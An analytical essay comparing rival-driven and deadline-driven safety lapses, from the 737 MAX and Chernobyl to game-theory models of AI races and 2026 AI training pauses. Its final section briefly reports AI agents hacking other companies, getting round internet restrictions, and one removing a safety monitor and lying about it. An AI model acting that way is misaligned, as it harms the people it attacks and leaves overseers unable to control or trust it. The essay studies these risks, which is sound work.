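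The airline record is a useful counterexample because it covers a whole industry over many years and counts deaths, unlike the studies of proteins, garages and footballers. Engines, weather radar and pilot training were improving at the same time, so accidents might have fallen even faster without the new competition. The government deregulated fares and routes but not safety. The FAA still certified aircraft and inspected airlines, and every competitor had to follow the same rules, as the vaccine companies did in 2020.

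Passengers also differ from drivers at an emissions test because they want a safe flight and notice crashes. But they cannot see how well an airline maintains its aircraft, and an airline that skips an inspection will usually get away with it for years.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other incidents afterwards, especially among the smaller airlines. An airline short of money may postpone maintenance or keep tired crews flying. A price war that cuts deeply into profits could therefore make airlines less safe, even though competition itself apparently did not. Bad management might also explain the link, since badly run airlines may both lose money and have accidents.

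Lack of money explains little about Boeing, which was spending billions on buying back its shares. It is a better explanation for the shuttle programme, whose budget had shrunk sharply in the decade before Columbia's last flight.

### Why the effects cannot be ranked

These results do not show whether rivals or deadlines are harder to resist, because the outcomes measured are too different to compare. Yellow cards rose by 42 percent in matches between rivals, and injuries rose by about 12 percent at companies that just met a forecast, but a yellow card does a player little harm, while an injury can take away a worker's livelihood. In the protein study, quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations, which cannot sensibly be converted into a number of withdrawn medicines.

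The studies also compare different amounts of pressure. Hill and Stein compare important proteins with unimportant ones, and the drug studies compare approvals just before a date with approvals at other times. A stronger competitor or a stricter deadline would presumably have had a larger effect. To rank rivals against deadlines, a researcher would need to know how much people stood to lose by waiting, and then compare a rival and a deadline that gave them the same amount to lose. Only the protein research comes close to measuring that loss, and it does so only for rivals.

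Some studies of rivals are experiments in which researchers decided who would face a rival. These are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of deadlines, which rely entirely on records of what organisations chose to do. But the experiments involved trivial sums of money, while the studies of deadlines concern real injuries and dangerous medicines.

A better test is possible in principle. Some drug companies are racing a competitor with a similar medicine and others are not, but the FDA reviews all their drugs under the same deadlines. Researchers could sort drugs into four groups, by whether they had a competitor and whether they were approved near the deadline, and compare their later safety. The competitor would put pressure on the company and the deadline would put pressure on the regulator, so the test would still compare two different organisations. But both pressures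 would act on the same product, and researchers could measure the effects of both by the harm to patients.

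## Is a rival harder to resist than a deadline?

No study has compared a rival with a deadline when people had the same amount to lose from each. The five cases allow a rough comparison, because for each we can ask what people would have lost by waiting and who could have allowed a delay. The table applies the five questions from the first section.

| Case | Who set the pace | Who could have allowed more time | What waiting would have cost | Recoverable? | When the pressure acted |
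|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Airbus, for the launch; Boeing's executives, for the training promise and output rate | Boeing's executives; after the first crash, also the FAA | Customers, if Boeing launched late; delayed profit, if it paused later | Customers mostly not, profit mostly | Mainly early, on the design |
| Challenger | NASA and the White House, with Ariane adding to the flight target | Thiokol's executives and NASA's managers | A day or so for the launch; many flights for a redesign | The launch yes, the customers partly | Early and late |
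| Columbia | NASA, under a test set by the White House | NASA's Administrator and the White House | NASA's standing, perhaps a larger station | The launch yes, political support uncertain | Late |
| Chernobyl | The Soviet government, for the reactor; the plant's managers, for the test | The ministries; the plant's managers | Some electricity for the reactor; very little for the test | Yes | Mainly early |
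| Covid-19 vaccines | Competing companies and the president | The FDA, for every company at once | Up to three weeks of sales, and some lives | Sales yes, lives no | Late |

Before each accident, identifiable people could have allowed more time, and most of what would have been lost by waiting could have been recovered. Boeing would have found it hardest to recover from airlines signing with Airbus for decades, but that risk affected a decision made seven years before the first crash. This pattern arises partly because investigators reconstruct the last days in most detail, and by then a competitor has usually had its effect.

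### Equal losses from a deadline and a rival

Suppose a firm can ship a product now, with a 10 percent risk of an accident, or test it further and cut the risk to 2 percent. If an accident would cost the firm $400 million, further testing lowers its expected loss from $40 million to $8 million, a saving of $32 million.

Suppose the firm has no competitor, but its owners have set a deadline and will penalise lateness. Waiting costs 8 plus the penalty, and shipping costs 40, so the firm ships only if the penalty exceeds 32. It waits if the penalty is 20 and ships if it is 50.

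That threshold depends on what the firm believes about the risk. If it has come to believe, after a run of uneventful launches, that shipping carries only a 5 percent risk, waiting seems to save just 12, so it ships to avoid the penalty of 20. Normalisation of deviance can therefore lead a firm to give in to a mild deadline it would otherwise resist.

If there is no penalty but the firm has a rival with the same choice, a firm that ships while the other waits takes 50 in sales from it. If both ship or both wait, no customers switch.

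| | Rival ships | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm ships** | −40 | +10 |
| **Firm waits** | −58 | −8 |

Shipping is better for the firm whether the rival ships (−40 against −58) or waits (+10 against −8). The rival reasons the same way, so both ship. No customers move when both ship, so neither firm gains the 50 it hoped for. Each expects to lose 40, although each would have lost only 8 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

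If the sales at stake fall from 50 to 20, shipping while the rival waits yields −20, and waiting while the rival ships yields −28. Waiting is now better whether the rival ships (−28 against −40) or waits (−8 against −20). The sales at stake would again have to exceed 32 for shipping to be better.

A firm whose rival is certain to ship early faces the same choice as a firm with a lateness penalty of 50, since either firm loses 40 by shipping early and 58 by waiting. For the same stake, then, a rival is no harder to resist than a deadline. A firm's owners can cancel a lateness penalty on their own, but neither of two rivals can remove the threat posed by the other. The rivals do have a way out that a firm under a deadline lacks, because neither loses sales if both wait. They could also welcome a regulator. A fine of more than 18 for shipping early would make waiting the better choice for both,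 because a firm gains only 18 by shipping early, whether or not its rival does. If the regulator fined only one of them, that firm would wait and lose 50 in sales.

### When one firm's accident hurts both

In the example, each firm pays only for its own accidents. Suppose instead any accident costs both firms 400, much as one bad vaccine might have damaged every maker. Shipping early still adds 32 to a firm's own expected loss, because the danger from the rival's product is the same whatever the firm does. The firm still ships when 50 is at stake and waits when 20 is. The shared danger only makes racing more expensive, since each firm's expected loss is now 80 if both ship early and 16 if both wait.

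*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Because all the racers would suffer the catastrophe, it cancels out of each one's decision. If coming second seems infinitely bad, racers have reason to drop whatever safety work slows them down.

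The result changes if the danger depends only on the riskiest product anyone has shipped, so that there is a single 10 percent risk if either firm ships early and a single 2 percent risk if both wait. A firm whose rival has already shipped now gains no safety by waiting. With 20 at stake, it loses 40 by shipping too and 60 by holding back. If the rival waits, the firm loses 20 by shipping and 8 by waiting. Each firm therefore does best by matching the other, so reducing the stake no longer stops the race unless each also trusts the other to wait.

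### *Racing to the Precipice*

Most later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum called *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

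A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Giving up 0.1 of safety raises a team's score exactly as much as being 0.1 more capable. If *μ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety seldom changes the winner. If *μ* is close to zero, safety cuts decide almost everything, and the teams end up taking no precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. With *n* teams, and with 1 as the upper limit on safety, the results are:

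- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
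|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because it shows which teams have a reason to cut safety. In a race of two, a team that doesn't know its own strength expects an even chance of winning, which is too much to put at risk by cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so lower safety rarely harms it, and it cuts deeply. When every team knows everyone's strength, a leader with a close second must cut safety to stay in front. A leader with a comfortable lead can be fully safe but no safer than that, so wide leads do not make up for narrow ones.

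In both cases where teams have information, the most capable team wins, so cutting safety changes the chance of disaster but not the winner. Similarly, both firms in the worked example took the extra risk without gaining a customer.

The model makes the restrictive assumptions that teams choose once, cannot respond to one another and cannot refuse to finish. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that developers may need some safety for their systems to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

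### Later models and one experiment

*To regulate or not* (2019) replaced the single choice with a series of development rounds. Safe teams pay an extra cost and work more slowly, and the model tracks which behaviours spread among many competitors. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) applied the same game to unevenly connected competitors. In each round the teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team caught cutting corners earns nothing. An unsafe team that works twice as fast as its safe rival takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. If its chance of being caught is above one in four, the risk more than cancels that advantage on average, not counting what the team saves on precautions.

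*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extended the 2013 model to include a promise by firms to share extremely large profits. Sharing makes losing to a rival less bad, which amounts to lower enmity in the model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage, *W*, as a variable. A country receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, so two evenly matched countries that both hold back can each expect 1 − *W*/2. The paper sets a racing country's safety level at 0.85. If that is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, even certain victory is worth only 0.85, so racing against a country that holds back cannot be the better choice when *W* is below 0.3. Lowering *W* has the same effect as cutting the stake from 50 to 20.

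*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing carries larger risks and smaller rewards than its supporters assume, and makes opponents more likely to race. A payoff table in which the rival's choice is independent of one's own leaves out that last effect.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants playing such a game were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they lagged, and they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. Their general attitude to risk did not fully explain this behaviour. Executives may behave differently from players of a simplified game, but the result for lagging players fits the 2013 model, in which weak teams cut safety the most.

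### When rivals can wait together

Competitors who meet repeatedly can do better than the one-off example suggests. Suppose the two firms face the same choice with every new product, and each waits until the other cheats by shipping early, then ships early in every later round. A firm that cheats gains 18 once, because it gets +10 instead of −8, but loses 32 in every later round. Waiting is the better choice if the firm values a result in the next round at least 36 percent as much as the same result now. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the figure rises to 60 percent. If a single win settles the market permanently, there are no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

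*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes firms that share a risk of disaster and can each permanently stop development. When the risk is low, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops and knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point.

If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. When firms suspect that their rival may never stop, low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, detecting a stop faster can even do harm, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first.

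*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If they can only race forever or keep to the safe pace together, both do better at the safe pace once racing carries a constant disaster risk above 5 percent a year. Whether each firm holds back also depends on what it could gain by pulling ahead. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

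This is compatible with the finding that information increases risk, because the two results concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot respond to their rivals' actions. In the newer models, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Knowing that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to hurry, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safer for the firm to stop too.

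Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the value of a rule that binds every competitor. In his example, three racing AI companies take 18 months to get from systems that automate coding to systems better than any human scientist. Under a common limit on the share of computing power they use to make models more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts this slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

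Gan also asked how much of the extra danger comes from the contest and how much from each company ignoring the harm its speed could do to the others. The contest accounts for over 90 percent if he removes it first, and 65 percent on average over both orders of removal. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because he took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest to produce the racing speed he had assumed.

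The vaccine companies met most of the conditions in these models. Anyone could check whether a company had completed two months of follow-up, the FDA applied the same standard to each company, and advance orders had lowered the stakes of finishing first. The companies also expected to keep selling other vaccines for decades.

### The argument that rivals are harder

Nobody inside a company can move a rival's date. Boeing's board could have delayed the MAX in 2011, but it could not have delayed the A320neo. That explains why Boeing re-engined the 737. It does not explain the guarantee of short training, the single sensor or the refusal to pause the Renton line, all of which Boeing could have changed while Airbus carried on. Having someone who can move a deadline also helps only if people ask for more time. NASA's Administrator could have moved the date, but his managers kept briefing him on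 the days left.

**A loss to a rival may be permanent.** Lockheed lost its race with the DC-10 and never built another airliner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who find coming second unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. But a company can also suffer permanent losses by going ahead with its response to a rival. An outside analyst's estimates in 2011 implied that re-engining the 737 would cost Boeing about $7 billion less than developing a new aircraft, but by January 2020 the 737 MAX crashes and grounding had cost the company nearly $19 billion. A new design would not have guaranteed safety either, since regulators grounded Boeing's all-new 787 in 2013 after two battery fires.

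An established company can often survive delays. Boeing kept thousands of orders while the FAA limited its output from 2024. A company without a backlog would have less protection, so the argument that a rival is harder to resist than a deadline is stronger for newcomers and for markets where one early win decides the competition.

A competitor gives people a moral excuse for taking a risk, because someone else will take it if they don't. The excuse works only when the harm would be much the same whoever caused it, as in the version of the example where the riskiest product endangers everyone. If Boeing had held the MAX back to correct MCAS, Airbus would not have killed those 346 people. In a race where any competitor could cause the same disaster, the excuse is more accurate but also more dangerous, because every competitor can use it.

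Deadlines also give people excuses. Thiokol's managers could tell themselves that they had failed to prove the launch unsafe, and Kazachkov at Chernobyl could cite the plan.

### The argument that deadlines are harder

Unlike a competitor, a superior can dismiss an engineer. Kazachkov, for example, expected to lose his job if he shut down the reactor. Suppose a manager in the worked example would personally lose 2 by being late and 10 if there were an accident. Waiting reduces the manager's expected loss from an accident by only 0.08 × 10, or 0.8, so the manager ships, even though the firm would save 32 by waiting.

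The same thing happens in companies with competitors. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the Boeing engineer who complained about synthetic airspeed wrote that "the fear of retaliation is high" despite official assurances. Punishment came from the employer in both settings. A competitor may even help slightly, because it gives a dismissed engineer somewhere else to work, an option a Soviet reactor operator hardly had.

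An outlet for dissent matters only if it reaches someone able and willing to stop the work. Dissent had little outlet at Chernobyl, since the state controlled the press and employed the inspectors. It had more at NASA, where Congress oversaw the agency, reporters followed it, and an outside task force warned that the Node 2 date carried significant risk, but NASA kept the date. Boeing had outlets as well. The *Seattle Times* reported the disorder at Renton weeks before the first crash, but production continued.

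No customer or competitor exposed the fault in the Soviet reactor or the Boeing 737 MAX. Soviet operators could not choose another reactor supplier, and few people outside the system could examine the design. Boeing had a rival, but Airbus had no obvious way to learn how MCAS worked. Airlines wanted short pilot training, much as drivers want an easy emissions test. Southwest was later reported to be losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded MAX aircraft.

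Customers also did little to punish Boeing once they knew about the fault. Boeing had nearly 4,700 MAX orders at the time of the first crash and 4,559 in June 2020, after fifteen months of grounding. The race model in which customers abandon an unsafe producer altogether therefore overstates the penalty in a market where buyers must wait several years for the alternative. Competition probably helps expose faults that customers can see and dislike, but they could not see MCAS until it failed.

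### When a rival becomes a target

A rival's threat usually reaches engineers as an internal deadline, with a superior who can punish lateness, as it did at NASA and Boeing. A target can also remain after the threat behind it has passed. In 2014 Boeing's staff magazine reported that the company was studying output above 47 aircraft a month if the market demanded it. By 2018 customers had already ordered years' worth of aircraft, but managers still refused to pause production.

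Leaders add to the pressure of such a target by talking about it. An article on SpaceRef, a space news site, argued that when managers preach safety but constantly emphasise schedule and cost, workers soon realise that schedule and cost come first.

Some pressure that people attribute to a rival may have other origins. Current and former employees told the House committee that Boeing had gradually put schedules and costs ahead of engineering after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, long before the A320neo. Harry Stonecipher, who became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant the company to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". People who contact an investigating committee are not a random sample of the workforce, but Stonecipher's remark supports their account. To check whether a target still reflects competition, a manager can ask which customer would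 leave if the target slipped by a month.

The threat from a rival may also be exaggerated, sometimes by people who benefit. NASA's plan for a second booster supplier helped lower Thiokol's price, although any competitor would have needed years to win business. In the worked example, two firms that have only 20 at stake but believe they have 50 will both ship, and each will lose 32 more than necessary.

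The 2013 model has the same weakness. A leader with *e* = 1 and a true lead of 0.8 should choose a safety level of 0.8, but if it thinks its lead is only 0.2, it will choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 percent.

Underestimating a rival can also cause trouble. In January 2011 Albaugh told Boeing's employees that Airbus would find re-engining harder than it expected, and that his customers struggled to see the point of it. Six months later American ordered 130 A320neos. If Boeing had taken the neo seriously from the start, it might have had several more months to develop its response.

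### What has loosened each kind of pressure

Rules that apply to all competitors have done the most to relieve pressure from rivals. The FDA's two-month standard, along with guaranteed purchases, relieved that pressure for the vaccine companies. The FAA's limit on Boeing shows that a regulator can also slow a single competitor if that company has enough orders to survive losing some market share.

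A government can also stop competing. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission attributed the "relentless pressure" for more flights to the country's reliance on the shuttle. It recommended that NASA match its flight rate to its resources and strictly control late cargo changes. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reported several actions over the following year that reduced the number of launches NASA had to provide. NASA cut its planned maximum from 24 flights a year to 16, although outside experts doubted that it could safely manage even that. The average cost of a flight rose sharply, so NASA remained under pressure to spread its fixed costs over many missions.

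Internal deadlines have sometimes given way easily. One request from the Kiev grid controller was enough to postpone the Chernobyl test by about nine hours, because the plant accepted that electricity came first. NASA cancelled Challenger's launch on 27 January when crosswinds exceeded a written limit, and it grounded the fleet in 2002 even though the Node 2 date was already fixed. Each time, people already agreed that the reason justified a delay. The engineers worried about cold O-rings or foam had no such agreement to rely on, so they had to persuade others that their concerns justified one.

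More often, an accident moved the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA keep a flight schedule consistent with its resources and regularly check whether its deadlines were adding unacceptable risk. NASA launched Node 2 in October 2007, 44 months after the date that its managers had been unwilling to postpone by a month or two. By then NASA had a new deadline, the shuttle's retirement in 2010, which President Bush had announced in January 2004.

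## AI companies deciding whether to wait

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, delayed training or releasing models while competitors continued. Unlike the vaccine companies, neither had a regulator to tell it how long to wait. Most of what outsiders know about the delays comes from the companies themselves.

### What the companies put off

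In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two firms in the previous section's example reason similarly, because a firm that waits alone loses sales. Yet Anthropic also held back a model, Mythos, from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that it had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise very critical of him.

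OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down in August. The first was that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. The second was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the level that OpenAI's own safety framework labels "Critical". For two weeks the company paused its newest models' reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but told newsletter readers that it had not paused all research, training or products.

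OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes, Fortune (2026) reported. The only figure it gave was for a new system to monitor the riskiest work, which adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic first said it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had temporarily paused some of its own advanced training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, but it also had problems with its own models. Testers at the AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

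In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the whole industry to slow down. AI systems were increasingly speeding up the development of their successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

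OpenAI paused again that month, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a slip of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does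 what its developers and users intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

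A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and a rule that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They announced no further delay of their own. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

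| When in 2026 | Company | What it put off | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| By 2 September | Anthropic | Some advanced training | Temporarily |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear whether it has ended |
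| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Google did not visibly slow down. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article about Amodei. In September Google had disclosed that its own AI broke into three companies during a test in May, so it had reason to be cautious. But a company trains a model months before releasing it, and Google may have delayed something without outsiders knowing.

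Anthropic and OpenAI did not stop either. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November. By late November, OpenAI had published figures for GPT-6.2 and a stronger model still in development, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Rivals and internal deadlines

Competition clearly affects these decisions. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers can probably switch between AI models much more easily than an airline can switch between aircraft, so a company that falls behind loses business faster than Boeing did but can also win it back faster. The loss would be permanent only if the leader's AI systems sped up its research so much that nobody else could catch up, which some people in the industry think is possible.

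The companies would face some pressures even without rivals. A company that has rented computing power months ahead pays for it whether or not a training run starts on time. It can use the machines for other work, which makes waiting cheaper but a delay harder to verify. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on the later stages anyway.

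Investors are another source of pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest flotation on record. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to the pretraining of a new model in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. The company listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. The share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's essay, but an index was adding the shares that day, so funds had to buy them regardless of the essay. Two weeks of trading cannot show how the company will behave when a delay threatens a quarterly forecast, a kind of pressure associated with more workplace injuries in the study described earlier.

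In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also set itself a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is an internal deadline by the definitions used for the earlier cases, because OpenAI could change it and would probably not lose customers by moving it back a month. The target would matter more if managers began to count down to it, as NASA's managers did to 19 February 2004.

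Anthropic's delay also has a deadline, in January. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by then. NASA's managers had a similar option before Columbia's last flight, but nobody wanted to use it. Whether Anthropic starts in January, and how it explains that decision, will show more about how it handles deadlines than the announcement did.

### How much time six weeks buys

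If the leading American company is three months ahead of the next, a six-week wait uses up almost half of its lead. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months, so the same wait would use up 12 to 23 percent of it.

The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI development built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later run with better methods.

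Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay that sets a company back weeks in the market may barely slow AI development as a whole. The estimate also doesn't measure whether Anthropic's security improved between November and January, which was the stated purpose of the delay. UA.News reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Stolen weights would let another developer use the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards, so even a delay that barely slows AI could be worthwhile.

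Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lifland's model suggests that this would have a larger effect than the six-week delay if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and nobody can yet check the model against events.

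### When every company bears the accident

A serious AI accident could hurt every developer, through public anger, emergency laws or direct damage. In the two-firm example, waiting cuts a firm's accident risk from 10 to 2 percent, and $50 million in sales is at stake. If either firm's accident costs both of them $400 million, the firm can expect, in millions of dollars:

| | Rival ships | Rival waits |
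|---|---|---|
| **Firm ships** | −80 | +2 |
| **Firm waits** | −98 | −16 |

A firm that waits alone loses, on average, 8 from its own accidents, 40 from its rival's and 50 in sales, for a total of 98. Sharing the harm gives a firm no new reason to wait, as the previous section explained, so shipping is still better by 18 whatever the rival does. But each firm now loses 64 more when both ship than when both wait, compared with 32 when the harm was not shared, so each should be willing to give up more for a rule that binds them both.

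The table leaves out people outside the firms. If an accident also cost them $2 billion, another invented figure, their expected loss would be $400 million when both firms ship, $240 million when one waits and $80 million when both wait. By waiting, a firm would therefore cut the public's expected loss by $160 million at a cost to itself of $18 million, but it would still have no financial reason to wait.

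Legal liability could change that. If a firm had to compensate outsiders in full for its own accidents, waiting would save it 0.08 × 2,400, or 192, far more than the 50 in sales, and it would wait even if no other firm did. Having to pay an eighth of the outsiders' losses would be just enough to make it wait. Amodei wants any new law to leave existing liability intact. But no company can pay out more than it is worth, and courts would struggle to trace some harms to one developer, so liability works best for accidents of moderate size.

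### The argument for staying in the race

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks a careful company at the front can lead the others to adopt better practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the policy. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is some evidence of such influence.

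Another reader of StanislavKrym's post argued for staying in the race by supposing that things would go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic hurried and 60 percent of the time if someone else did. If Anthropic dropped out, the chance of disaster would then double from 20 to 40 percent. This argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, and every company is inclined to believe that about itself. It also depends on Anthropic's presence not making the others hurry, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If the extra competition raised Anthropic's own risk to 40 percent, staying in would not lower the chance of disaster.

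The argument is also about dropping out, but a company can wait six weeks without doing that. If it has a three-month lead, it can wait that long and still be ahead. The lead gives it a limited amount of time to wait, and it has to decide when to use it.

### Leaving alignment research to AI

Many developers expect AI systems to do much of the research on alignment themselves. Later models will be more useful researchers than today's, so most of this work would happen when models are very capable, and that is when a company would most want to wait. But the same models could also make their successors more capable, so a company that used them only for alignment would give up its fastest progress just as its rivals had most to gain from carrying on.

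A simple calculation shows what matters. Suppose a company is three months ahead, measured at today's pace of research, and stops improving its models to work on alignment until its rival catches up. If AI systems make research on capabilities *c* times faster, the rival needs only 3/*c* months. If they make alignment research *s* times faster, the company completes

3 × *s*/*c*

months of alignment work, measured at today's pace. When AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the lead buys three months' worth. If capabilities research goes eight times faster and alignment research only four times faster, it buys six weeks' worth. This assumes that both companies' research speeds up equally. A leader that automated its research well before anyone else might find its lead growing.

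There are reasons to expect alignment to lag. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI will help with alignment but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining, where he sees a chance of many fundamental advances as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. People have to check research done by AI, and their checking does not speed up by itself. In October OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Research by such an agent would need very close checking.

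Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks current models can already teach researchers a lot about alignment, and that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If he means a year or two of work at today's pace, a company with a three-month lead would need AI to speed up alignment research four to eight times as much as capabilities research. If all the American companies slowed down together and could use their 6 to 12 month lead over China, the ratio would need to be between one and four. Lifland does not believe a year or two would be enough, even with AI doing much of the research.

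The earlier cases give some reason to worry about any plan that leaves safety work until later. The designers of Chernobyl's reactor and the managers of NASA's boosters had remedies in mind and kept putting them off. An AI company that relies on automated alignment research would have to discover the remedy as well as find time for it.

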